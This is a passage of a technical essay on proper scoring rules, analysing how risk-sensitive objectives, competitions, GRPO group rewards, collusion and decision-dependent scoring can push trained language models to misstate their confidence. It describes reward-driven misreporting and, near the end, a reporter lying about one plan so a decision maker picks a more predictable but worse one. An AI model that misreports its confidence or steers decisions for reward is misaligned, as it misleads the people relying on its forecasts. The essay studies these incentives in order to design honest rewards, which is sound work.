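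The clipping limit has to match the weight on the log score. With the log score at full weight and a bonus of 1 for a right answer, the program would have to treat every confidence below about 27% as 27%, which would hide most of the model's doubt. With Rewarding Doubt's limit of 0.001, the bonus would have to be about 6.9.

The Brier score avoids both problems. It needs no floor, and RLCR's bonus of 1 is large enough. Boundedness alone does not explain this, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits it. The doubled Brier score is also bounded, but with the same bonus it still rewards deliberate mistakes.

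### The best report under a nonlinear utility

A transformation can also come from the reporter. Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function u, which gives the value that the reporter places on each score. A risk-averse reporter's utility flattens as the score rises, so the reporter accepts a lower average score in return for less variation. A risk-seeking reporter's utility steepens. Either way the reporter maximizes

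q · u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − q) · u(S(r, 0)).

Under the Brier score, a small increase in the report raises the score at the rate 2(1 − r) if the event happens and lowers it at the rate 2r if it does not. At the best report the two effects balance after weighting by their probabilities and by the slope of the utility function, u′. This gives

r / (1 − r) = [q / (1 − q)] · [u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0))].

The odds of the report are therefore the odds of the belief multiplied by the ratio of the two slopes. The same equation holds for every smooth, strictly proper rule. For a risk-neutral reporter, the slopes are equal, so honesty is best. A report above 50% scores higher if the event happens. A risk-averse reporter's utility function is flatter at higher scores, so the ratio is below 1 and the report moves toward 50%.

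A common choice is exponential utility, u(s) = −e^(−θs), where θ measures risk aversion. The ratio is then e^(−θ(2r − 1)). With θ = 1 and a belief of 0.9, the best report is about 0.825, where the ratio is 0.52 and reduces odds of 9 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1. A negative θ describes risk seeking, with u(s) = e^(−θs). The table gives the best report under the Brier score.

| Belief | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
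|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.684 | 0.867 |
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.944 | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) give an example in which an investor pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − y)²] for a forecast of whether a project will succeed. If the analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75, the honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 in either case, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it.

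For such an analyst, multiplying every payment by a positive number can now change the best report. Doubling the Brier score has the same effect as doubling θ, so with θ = 1 it lowers the best report for a belief of 0.9 from 0.825 to 0.760. Under exponential utility, adding a fixed amount to every payment still doesn't change the best report.

The same θ shifts the best report more under the log score than under the Brier score. Under the log score, the odds of the best report are the odds of the belief raised to the power 1/(1 + θ). With θ = 1, a reporter with a belief of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, states the square root of those odds, which is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. As θ approaches −1, the best report moves toward certainty for any belief other than one half. At θ = −1, the utility of the log score is the linear rule.

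### Objectives that favor bad or good results

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which makes it risk neutral. Developers can choose risk-sensitive objectives instead, but *CurveRL* (2026) notes that research has not settled on one best measure. The usual candidates are exponential utility and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst results, up to a chosen fraction of all results.

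Suppose that a model gives the same report for a set of events it cannot tell apart, each with a 90% chance of happening, and that the reward is the Brier score. For reports above one half, the events that do not happen get the worst scores. They make up 10% of all events but 20% of the worst half. The best report under a CVaR objective on the worst half is therefore 0.8. If the objective covers only the worst fifth, the best report is 0.5. A developer who adopts such an objective to prevent disasters would also be teaching the model to understate its confidence.

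Risk seeking has a practical attraction, which is that it can help a model find better answers. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a choice among 100 options. The best option pays 1, but the learner starts out concentrated on another that pays 0.6. Ordinary training stays there, while sufficiently risk-seeking training finds the best option. For each question, their objective is

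(1/β) · ln(average of e^(βR) over the model's samples),

where R is a sample's reward. As β approaches zero this becomes the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the highest reward among the samples. In training, each sample's advantage over the others depends on e^(βR) instead of R, so the best samples count for more. On six sets of mathematics problems, the method raised the chance that at least one of several answers was right, without reducing the accuracy of single answers.

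Jiang and colleagues take the exponential average over attempts at one question. If R were a proper score, those attempts would all face the same outcome, and this objective would favor reports that vary across attempts. The last two columns of the table, where reports are simply pushed toward certainty, apply when the average covers events with different outcomes.

Suppose again that the model cannot tell its events apart and that 70% of them happen. With the Brier score and β = 4, reporting 0.7 every time gives the objective a value of −0.21. Reporting 1 on 71% of attempts and 0 on the rest raises it to −0.15, because some attempts are exactly right whether or not the event happens. But a single report from this second policy has an average Brier score of −0.42, twice as bad as under the honest policy. With the Brier score, always reporting the honest probability remains the best policy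 as long as β is at most 2. This includes every negative β, since aversion to risk across samples only penalizes variety in the reports.

An objective that counts only the best of several samples rewards variety, even with just two samples. With two independent attempts and the same belief of 0.7, a model that always reports 0.7 gets a best score of −0.21 on average. If it instead reports 0.91 or 0.49 with equal probability on each attempt, the average rises to −0.17, because the report closer to the outcome often turns up and the worse score doesn't count.

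*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes training for the best of several samples as a protection against overconfidence. In that paper, overconfidence refers to the probability with which a model generates one answer. This differs from the confidence the model reports, because a model can spread its attempts over many answers and still write "99% confident" after each one.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers deployed systems that let a model act only when its stated confidence is high enough. It argues that picking the best of several finished outputs can worsen calibration in such a system, even if the program that ranks them makes no errors.

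There seem to be no direct tests of these predictions. Jiang and colleagues rewarded right answers and measured accuracy, so their results do not show what risk seeking does to stated probabilities. There also seem to be no experiments that train a model on a proper score with a CVaR objective, or that compare score clipping with report clipping. The reports given here for these objectives are calculated for the best policy, which a model may not reach in training.

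### Correcting for a known attitude to risk

Researchers encountered this problem in people long before anyone trained language models this way. In 1970, Winkler and Murphy examined how nonlinear utility affects probability scores. Later researchers have tried to remove that effect by either changing the payment or interpreting the report differently.

If the designer knows the utility function, the payment can cancel it. The designer chooses payments whose utility to the reporter is a proper score. For a reporter with exponential utility and θ = 1, one such rule pays

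−ln(1 + (1 − r)²) if the event happens and −ln(1 + r²) if it does not.

The utility of this payment is the Brier score minus 1, so honest reporting is best. Liu and Saona show that, for a given θ, every proper rule for such a reporter comes from a convex curve in this way. The correction works only if θ is right. For example, a risk-neutral reporter with a belief of 0.9 who received these payments would do best by reporting about 0.94.

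In 2009, Offerman and colleagues corrected the reports instead. They measured how a person reports probabilities that the experimenter knows, such as the chance that a die shows less than six, and then reversed the distortion in that person's other reports. If someone reports 0.825 for a known probability of 0.9, the experimenter reads the same person's report of 0.825 about an election as 0.9. This assumes that people distort their reports about dice and elections in the same way. A correction fitted to a language model's reports would need a similar assumption.

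No fixed payment rule works for every attitude to risk and still reveals exact probabilities. Liu and Saona prove that a rule that is proper for every positive θ can take only two forms, apart from some freedom in what it pays for reports of exactly 0 or 1. Either the report makes no difference to the payment, or the rule pays one amount when the outcome reported as likelier occurs and a smaller amount otherwise. The second form gives a reporter reason to say whether their belief is above or below 50%, but not to distinguish 60% from 90%.

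### Paying in chances to win

Chance payments get around this limit. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, the score decides the probability of winning a fixed prize. With the Brier score, that probability could be

1 − (r − y)².

A reporter who believes 0.9 wins the prize with probability 0.91 by reporting 0.9, about 0.904 by reporting 0.825, and 0.90 by reporting 1. Because the only possible outcomes are the prize and nothing, expected utility is the utility of nothing plus the probability of winning times the extra utility of the prize. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing therefore does best by maximizing the probability of winning, which means reporting honestly, whatever the shape of their utility function.

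Karni proposed another method in 2009 that achieves the same result. The experimenter draws a random number x between 0 and 1. When x is below the report, the participant wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise, the participant wins it with probability x. Honest participants always get whichever chance they consider better. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, an experimental comparison of two versions of Karni's method, points out that the method doesn't require participants to be risk neutral or to maximize expected utility.

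People still misreport under lottery payment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40% when participants had clear information about the binarized rule's incentives. Only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. Honest reports were most common when participants were not told the sizes of the incentives. The false reports were too close to the middle, and risk aversion would push reports the same way under an ordinary Brier payment.

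Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, also let people choose directly among the rule's incentives. Most did not choose the theoretically best option, so misunderstood instructions are not the whole explanation. Part of the reason may be that misreporting can have little effect on the chance of winning. Someone with a belief of 0.9 who reports 0.8 lowers that chance from 91% to 90%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

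These findings do not transfer directly to a policy gradient, which reinforces rewarded outputs whether or not the model understands the reward rule. A developer could reward a model by lottery, giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Any fixed increasing transformation of that reward would leave the honest report best, but the lottery would add noise. When the true probability is 0.7, the average advantage of reporting 0.7 rather than 0.9 reaches twice its standard error after about 84 events under the ordinary Brier score, and after about 550 with a separate lottery draw for each report.

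Lottery payment also fails for some of the objectives described above. If even an honest reporter loses 9% of the time, an objective on the worst 5% of results cannot distinguish between reports, because those results are all losses whatever the model reports. If the objective is the better of two attempts, each with its own draw, lottery payment removes the incentive to vary the reports but creates an incentive to understate confidence. A second attempt helps most when the first is likely to lose, so the model gains by improving its chances in the less likely outcome. With a belief of 0.9, the best report is about 0.68.

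Lottery payment fails under GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards for a different reason. A fixed utility function gives a win the same value whether or not the event happened, but the division sets that value after the outcome is known. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and all reports are close to it. If the event happens, 91% of the reports win and the standard deviation is 0.29. If it does not, 51% win and the standard deviation is 0.50. After the division, a win therefore counts about 1.7 times as much when the event happens.

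For a large group of samples, the effective target is then about 0.80 instead of 0.70. The target rises as the reports rise toward it, and the two meet at about 0.90. The model would therefore report 90% for events that happen 70% of the time, which is still less extreme than the drift to certainty under the ordinary Brier score.

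## Do reporters stay truthful when they compete?

A prize for the best score rewards exaggeration, even when every reporter is neutral toward risk. Suppose two reporters both believe that an event has a probability of 0.7, and the one with the higher Brier score wins. If both report 0.7, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. If one reports 0.71 instead, that reporter scores higher whenever the event happens, and so wins 70% of the time. The exaggeration lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0001, but the prize depends only on who comes first. The other reporter can respond with 0.72, and neither has a reason to stop before 1. When both report 1, they tie again, and a reporter who went back to 0.7 would win only 30% of the time.

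An accurate forecaster who reports honestly may have no chance of winning a competition. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three forecasters and an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice never wins, even though her report is exactly right, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1.

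People respond to such incentives. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modeled the games, then the other contestants' likely entries, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

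Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled two such rivals who forecast a single event. Each receives a mixture of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

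In a simplified example, a reporter who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 receives the Brier score plus a bonus of 0.05 for beating a rival. The rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the outcome. Within that range, each percentage point added to the report raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. The best report is 0.75, which wins 60% of the time and lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0025 compared with reporting 0.7. Doubling the bonus moves the best report to 0.80.

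Exaggerated reports are still informative, and Lichtendahl and Winkler show how a decision maker can correct for the competition. Witkowski and colleagues mention a later model, by Lichtendahl and others, in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Simple averaging gives too much weight to what all the forecasters already know, and exaggeration offsets this. But better methods of combining forecasts can make that correction with honest reports.

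### Paying the difference between scores

Competition need not cause exaggeration if the payment reflects how far ahead a reporter is. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each reporter i

S(rᵢ, y) − the average of S(rⱼ, y) over the other reporters j.

These payments add up to zero, so the less accurate reporters pay the more accurate ones. Reporter i cannot change the average of the others' scores, which is fixed for each outcome, so subtracting it leaves i's best report unchanged. If two reporters both believe the probability is 0.7 and one reports 0.7, the other expects to earn 0 by also reporting 0.7, −0.0001 by reporting 0.71 and −0.09 by reporting 1.

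The argument also works when the rivals know more than reporter i. Their scores may depend on the outcome in ways that i cannot predict, but they still don't depend on i's report. Other competitive payments lack this property. Witkowski and colleagues describe a payment equal to the reporter's own score, on a scale from 0 to 1, times a rival's report. Honesty is best if the rival's report is a fixed number. But if the rival always knows the outcome, the payment is zero whenever the event does not happen, so the reporter should report 1 whatever they believe.

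Rewarding each reporter with its share of the total score also fails to keep reports truthful, because the total depends on the outcome. Suppose the score is 1 − (r − y)², the reporter believes 0.7 and the rival reports 0.9. If the event does not happen, the rival scores only 0.19, so the total is small and a slightly better score raises the reporter's share more than it would if the event happened. The reporter therefore does best by reporting about 0.66 instead of 0.7.

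### Awarding one prize by lottery

Contest organizers often want a single winner, because one large prize attracts attention and is simple to pay, or because they have one job to fill. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no such contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Once the rivals have reported, a reporter's own report determines only which outcomes would make them win. There are finitely many sets of winning outcomes but infinitely many beliefs, so the reporter sometimes has no reason to report two different beliefs differently.

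Their solution is a lottery whose odds depend on the scores, called the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF). With n reporters and a strictly proper score R between 0 and 1, reporter i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) · [R(rᵢ, y) − the average of R(rⱼ, y) over the other reporters j].

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. Each is a positive multiple of the competitive payment plus a constant, so reporting honestly gives the best chance of winning. In the opening example, a reporter facing an honest rival wins with probability 0.5 by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.71 lowers that probability to 0.49995, and reporting 1 lowers it to 0.455. As with other lottery payments, the reporter's attitude to risk makes no difference.

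The drawback is that luck plays a large part in who wins. If the true probability is 0.7 and the rival reports 0.9, a reporter who says 0.7 wins only 52% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that this is close to unavoidable. With two forecasters and one event, no other contest can give the more accurate forecaster a better chance of winning if it also keeps honesty strictly best, treats both forecasters alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favors the more accurate one. No such contest can rank forecasters by the log score either, because that score has no lower limit.

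With several events, the organizer can pick one at random and run the lottery on it. Honesty is then best even if the events are related. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning exceeds 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 would win at most 2% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. For honesty to be best under I-ELF, though, learning about one event must not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

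I-ELF needs many events to identify the best forecaster reliably. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes with 99 who are always wrong. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each rival has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has two wins on average, and at least one rival probably has more. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events I-ELF needs grows roughly in proportion to n ln n, where n is the number of forecasters.

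They reduce this number by accepting a little dishonesty. Their contest uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, and picks each reporter with a probability proportional to

e^(η × the reporter's total Brier score),

where η is a small positive number. When η is small, the chance of winning is nearly a linear function of the score on any one event, so it behaves almost like a proper score. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η away from the reporter's belief is a mistake, because some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the rivals do. Their proof assumes that reporters treat events as independent and do not learn from one another's reports.

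The table shows how many events their formulas require for a 95% chance of picking a forecaster whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. Multiplicative weights uses η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within 0.01 of beliefs.

| Contest | Honesty | Events, 100 reporters | Events, 1,000 reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score wins | assumed | 1,500 | 2,000 |
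| I-ELF | exact | 444,000 | 5,600,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | approximate | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These numbers of events are enough even in the worst case, so a real contest may need far fewer. How they grow with the number of reporters is more informative. With ten times as many reporters, I-ELF needs about 13 times as many events, while multiplicative weights needs only about 1.3 times as many. The Kaggle contest that Landgraf won had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, which is too few events for either guarantee to apply.

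A training program rarely needs such a lottery, since it can give every model a fractional reward. But a developer who compares several finished models and keeps only one is again awarding a single prize. If the models do not adapt to this contest, keeping the one with the highest total score works well when there are enough events. If the developer trains new versions from each winner and uses few events each time, exaggeration can spread because models that exaggerate win more often.

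### Reporters who want influence

Some reporters compete for influence over a combined forecast rather than for a prize. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, combined election polls and gave more weight to pollsters with better records. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) models experts who want as much weight as possible. After each event, the aggregator multiplies an expert's weight by a positive number f(r, y), where r is the expert's report and y is the outcome. The expert therefore maximizes the expected value of f, so honesty is best exactly when f is a proper scoring rule.

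A common choice for f is 1 minus a small multiple of the expert's error. This rule is strictly proper with the squared error. With the absolute error, which FiveThirtyEight mainly used to rate pollsters at the time, it is a version of the linear rule, and experts do best by reporting 0 or 1. For example, if two experts believe the event has probability 0.49 and 1, they report 0 and 1. With equal weights, their reports average 0.5, although their beliefs average 0.745.

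How much an aggregator loses by keeping experts honest depends on how it measures its own errors. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. With honest experts, an aggregator that randomizes its predictions can make its average regret per event approach zero over time. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural algorithm can do this with selfish experts if the aggregator's loss is absolute error. Their best truthful algorithm keeps the total loss within about 2.62 times that of the best expert.

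When an aggregator must predict "yes" or "no" without randomizing, the long-run factor is 2 with honest experts. With selfish experts, a truthful algorithm based on the spherical score keeps the factor to at most 3.41. The factor can reach 4 under the standard algorithm, which gives experts a reason to report 0 or 1, so the truthful algorithm predicts better in the worst case.

An expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight. When experts care about that share, as in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020), even scoring by squared error can give them a reason to misreport. Suppose three experts start with equal weights, and the aggregator multiplies each weight by 1 minus half the expert's squared error. Two of them report 0, and the third believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose half their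 weight, so a good score gains the third expert more influence than it would if the event didn't happen. The third expert therefore does best by reporting about 0.53 instead of 0.5.

Freeman and colleagues restore honesty by comparing each expert's loss with the weighted average loss before updating. In their Weighted-Score Update (WSU),

new share = old share × [1 − η(own loss − weighted average loss)].

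The shares still add up to 1, and an expert's new share is a linear function of that expert's own loss. With a proper loss, an expert therefore maximizes its expected share by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) generalizes this to say that updates linear in the loss give experts an incentive to report truthfully, which the usual families of learning algorithms fail to do.

WSU achieves this form of honesty with low regret, at most 2√(T ln K) after T events with K experts. With ten experts, that bound is about 0.10 per event after 1,000 events and 0.01 after 100,000. For losses in general, no algorithm can improve on this growth rate, even with honest experts. For squared error, however, an aggregator with honest experts can keep its total regret from growing with T. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm could match that.

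The paper also tests the algorithms on forecasts of American football games from two seasons of 267 games each. WSU performed almost exactly like the standard multiplicative algorithm, but another algorithm, which gives forecasters no incentive to report truthfully, beat both. All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the test does not show how forecasters would have changed their reports under each algorithm.

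If the aggregator sees only the forecast of the expert it chooses, keeping experts honest may add more to its regret. Freeman and colleagues' algorithm for this case has regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for the best algorithms when experts are assumed to be honest. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that the algorithm's regret can reach this order, but leaves open whether another truthful algorithm could do better.

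WSU's guarantee also assumes that experts care only about their share after the next event. An expert who plans further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gain is negligible in Freeman and colleagues' examples. Frongillo and colleagues show that multiplicative weights can handle experts with longer horizons, because these experts' reports stay close to their beliefs. Its regret, measured against the best expert's actual beliefs, is at most 2√(10T ln K), about three times WSU's bound.

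Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) achieve exact honesty for such experts in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Before each choice, their algorithm reruns a lottery over all past events. For each event, it picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with a probability of 1/2 plus a quarter of the expert's loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert's loss affects only their own chance of a penalty, which rises linearly with the loss. Honest reports are therefore best for every future round, again provided that experts treat events as unrelated.

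The regret of this algorithm grows roughly with √(TK) instead of √(T ln K). For K = 100 experts, √K is 10 and √(ln K) is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful algorithm can avoid this higher regret, but they have no proof.

### Reporting in turn

Subtracting a rival's score keeps a reporter truthful only if the reporter cannot change the rival's report. That condition can fail when people report in turn, as they do in a prediction market. In the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, the market displays a current probability. Anyone can replace it and earn the new report's score minus the old one's. The sponsor pays only the last report's score minus the first one's, because the scores in between cancel. With the log score and an opening report of 0.5, the sponsor pays at most about 0.69.

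A trader who reports only once should be honest, because the previous report is already fixed. Traders who can choose when to report, or who can report again, may do better by waiting or bluffing.

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each sees only their own coin. The event is that the two coins match. The market uses the Brier score and opens at 0.52, the probability of a match before anyone looks. If Alice has heads, she believes the probability of a match is 0.6, and if she has tails, she believes it is 0.4. Once she reports this honestly, Bob can infer how her coin landed and knows whether the coins match. Alice gains 0.0096 on average by going first and Bob gains 0.24 by going second, so both would prefer to wait.

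Alice gains even more from bluffing if she can report again after Bob. Suppose she has heads but reports 0.4. Her expected gain from this first report is −0.034. Bob concludes that she has tails, so he reports 0 when the coins match and 1 when they do not. Alice can now infer Bob's coin and reverse his report, which earns her 1. Her total is about 0.97, compared with 0.006 if she had reported honestly, because Bob would then have left her nothing to correct.

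Bob would ignore Alice's first report if he expected her to bluff, but then he could not learn from an honest one either. The example is extreme because each coin reveals almost nothing without the other. If both traders had seen the same evidence, the first to report would collect the whole gain, and neither would have a reason to wait. A developer who trained several models on such a market could therefore get honest early reports on some kinds of question and strategic ones on others.

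### Reporters who coordinate

A group can manipulate a prize contest more easily than one reporter can. If one partner reports 0 on an event and another reports 1, one of them gets a perfect score whatever happens and beats every rival who reports something in between. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed each participant two entries, so one person could do this on a decisive game without a partner.

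Aggregators that update weights with a proper scoring rule resist some collusion. Roughgarden and Schrijvers calculate each member's expected weight using that member's own belief, and prove that a group's total expected weight is highest when every member reports honestly, because each member's weight depends only on their own report. The proof does not cover groups that can divide money among themselves after the outcome is known.

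Reporters who collude can make a guaranteed profit when they disagree. Suppose a sponsor pays the Brier score to two reporters who believe 0.4 and 0.8. If both are honest, their scores total −0.40 if the event happens and −0.80 if it does not. If both report 0.6 instead, the totals are −0.32 and −0.72. They gain 0.08 either way and can split it. The sponsor still learns the average of their beliefs, but no longer learns that they disagree.

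Using score differences as rewards doesn't prevent this. With a third reporter, the pair still gains 0.04 in total, all of it taken from the third reporter's reward. The scheme fails only if everyone joins, because the rewards then add up to zero, or if the partners already share a belief. Copies of one model with the same evidence would gain little from it, but different models, or copies with different evidence, could gain more.

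### Samples of one model as rivals

GRPO also makes samples compete, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward. Apart from a constant factor, the result is Kilgour and Gerchak's payment. This competition does not discourage truthful reports if each sample's reward depends only on its own report and the outcome, as it does in the experiments with RLCR and AlphaBet.

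Other rewards deliberately depend on the whole group, for example to encourage varied answers. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues work out what GRPO then optimizes. For an answer a, let own(a) be the reward that a sample with this answer can expect, and let ext(a) be the total reward that the other samples can expect when it gives this answer. They prove that, with K samples in a group, the average update favors answers according to

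own(a) + α · ext(a), with α = −1/(K − 1).

An update that increased the group's average reward would need α = 1. Under GRPO, each sample's effective reward is its own reward minus the average of the others' rewards. These differences add up to zero, so training favors answers that lower the other samples' rewards.

Their test on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries, resembles a scoring-rule problem. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country and expresses probabilities through how often it gives each answer. Let t(a) be the share of people in the country who give answer a, and π(a) the share of the model's samples that do. A sample's reward is 2t(a) minus the fraction of the other samples that gave the same answer. The average reward is a constant minus the squared distance between π and t, so it is highest only when the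 model's answer frequencies match the survey's.

Here own(a) is 2t(a) − π(a), and ext(a) is a constant minus π(a). The update therefore favors answers according to

2t(a) − (1 + α) · π(a).

With α = 1, the model settles where π equals t. With two samples, GRPO has α = −1 and the second term vanishes, so the update always favors the most popular answer. If two samples agree, both receive the same penalty, and subtracting the average cancels it. For a country split 70% to 30%, the formula predicts that GRPO ends at 100% to 0% with groups of two or four, and at about 97% to 3% with groups of eight.

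The experiment confirmed the prediction by testing a 9-billion-parameter model on 510 questions it had not seen in training. The model's average squared distance from the survey results rose from 0.197 before training to 0.491 after GRPO with two samples. Team-GRPO, a corrected method that credits each sample with what it adds to the group's average reward, reduced the distance to 0.081. GRPO with groups of four or eight samples ended at about 0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, so subtracting the average was enough to cause the failure.

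The same subtraction was useful in the earlier example of two draft forecasts that share one outcome, where it removed the reward for influencing that outcome. GRPO's tournament can help or harm, depending on whether the designer wanted a sample's effect on the other samples to count.

### Whether several learners settle on honesty

When separate models train together, each faces rivals that keep changing, but each can still learn to report truthfully if it receives its own proper score. If a model's expected Brier score approaches the best possible, its reports approach the true probabilities, whatever the other models do. This also holds when the program subtracts the other models' scores, as long as the models cannot affect one another's reports.

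Rivals matter much more when there is no outcome to score against. Peer prediction methods handle such cases by rewarding people according to how their reports compare with other people's. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) study two agents who each see a yes-or-no signal on a series of similar tasks. Under the Correlated Agreement method, an agent earns 1 point if its report matches the partner's on the current task, and loses 1 point if it matches the partner's report on the previous task. Two honest agents gain on average because their signals are related.

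Two agents who always say "yes" earn nothing, but neither can gain by changing alone. Both can therefore have no regret without ever revealing a signal. Feng and colleagues prove that under every payment method based on a limited number of recent reports, some no-regret learners never become honest.

Suppose two agents each choose among four strategies (honesty, reversing the signal, always "yes" and always "no") according to the total reward each strategy has earned so far. If they exploit the leading strategy fully enough, then under Correlated Agreement they end up either both honest or both reversing their signals. The more both have earned from honesty, the more often they choose it and the more it earns. Telling honesty from reversal requires outside information, such as which answer is more common.

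The proof covers pairs of agents that receive yes-or-no signals and keep a running total for each strategy. A language model trained by policy gradient keeps no such totals, so the result is encouraging only by analogy.

A prize for the best score is worse, because honest reporting by both competitors is not even an equilibrium. A program that gives 1 to whichever of two samples has the better Brier score and 0 to the other keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation. The prize is therefore also likely to push reports toward 0 or 1.

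A decisive experiment would train several separate models on questions with known true probabilities, like the weighted coin flips that Levy used, so researchers could distinguish exaggeration from ignorance. Different groups of models would train on different rewards: each model's own Brier score, its score minus the others' average, a prize for the highest score, or its share of influence over a combined forecast. The researchers would vary the number of rivals and whether the models see one another's reports. They would measure how far and in which direction each report differs from the true probability, and how accurate the combined forecast is.

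When reports are hidden, the theory predicts that the first two rewards produce the same honest reports and that the prize produces exaggeration. If models trained on score differences also exaggerated, the cause would have to be how they learn, since their incentives favor honesty. The researchers could then give the models trained for the prize new questions with no contest in the prompt. Honest reports would suggest that these models had learned to exaggerate only to win, while continued exaggeration would mean that the contest had changed how they report probabilities in general.

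## Can the incentive to steer outcomes be removed?

When people act on a report, an ordinary proper score rewards the reporter for making events more predictable. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove that incentive. Some change the question or the reward, and others give no reward for a report that people have read. The proposals differ in what a designer has to know in advance and in which reports they make honest.

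### Asking what would follow from each action

A forecast usually changes an outcome because somebody acts on it. The decision maker can therefore ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. Any single forecast is wrong, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen. But separate forecasts of many infections without distancing and few with it are correct whatever the officials decide.

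Boeken and colleagues call the target forecast-invariant if, given the action, the outcome's probability doesn't depend on the forecast. This fails if an alarming forecast makes readers stay at home whatever the officials decide. It also fails if officials act on private reports of a dangerous new variant. If they impose distancing despite a mild forecast, they have probably seen such reports, so infections are more likely than if an alarming forecast had led to the same decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a designer knows only which variables influence which, forecast-invariance is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

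The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about lunch at each nearby restaurant. The reporter can still influence which dish the professor orders.

### Why ordinary scores still reward steering

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because only the forecast for the chosen action receives a score. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 and plan B with probability 0.25. The decision maker chooses the plan with the higher reported chance of success and applies the log score to the forecast for that plan. An honest reporter gets plan A chosen and expects a score of ln 0.5, or −0.693. If the reporter states 0.2 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B, the decision maker chooses plan B. Its outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.562.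 The false report about plan A doesn't lower the reporter's score, because nobody tries plan A, but it halves the decision maker's chance of success.

Under the Brier score, the same lie raises the expected score from −0.25 to −0.1875. That advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 50 decisions, so a policy-gradient learner that tries both reports could quickly learn to steer. The harm depends on the goal, however. If the two plans succeeded with probability 0.75 and 0.5, the better plan would also be the more predictable one, and the reporter would have an incentive to get the decision maker to choose it.

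Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem affects every symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to say which are desirable. When a decision maker relies on a single reporter and always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule guarantees both that the action is the best one and that the forecast for it is honest.

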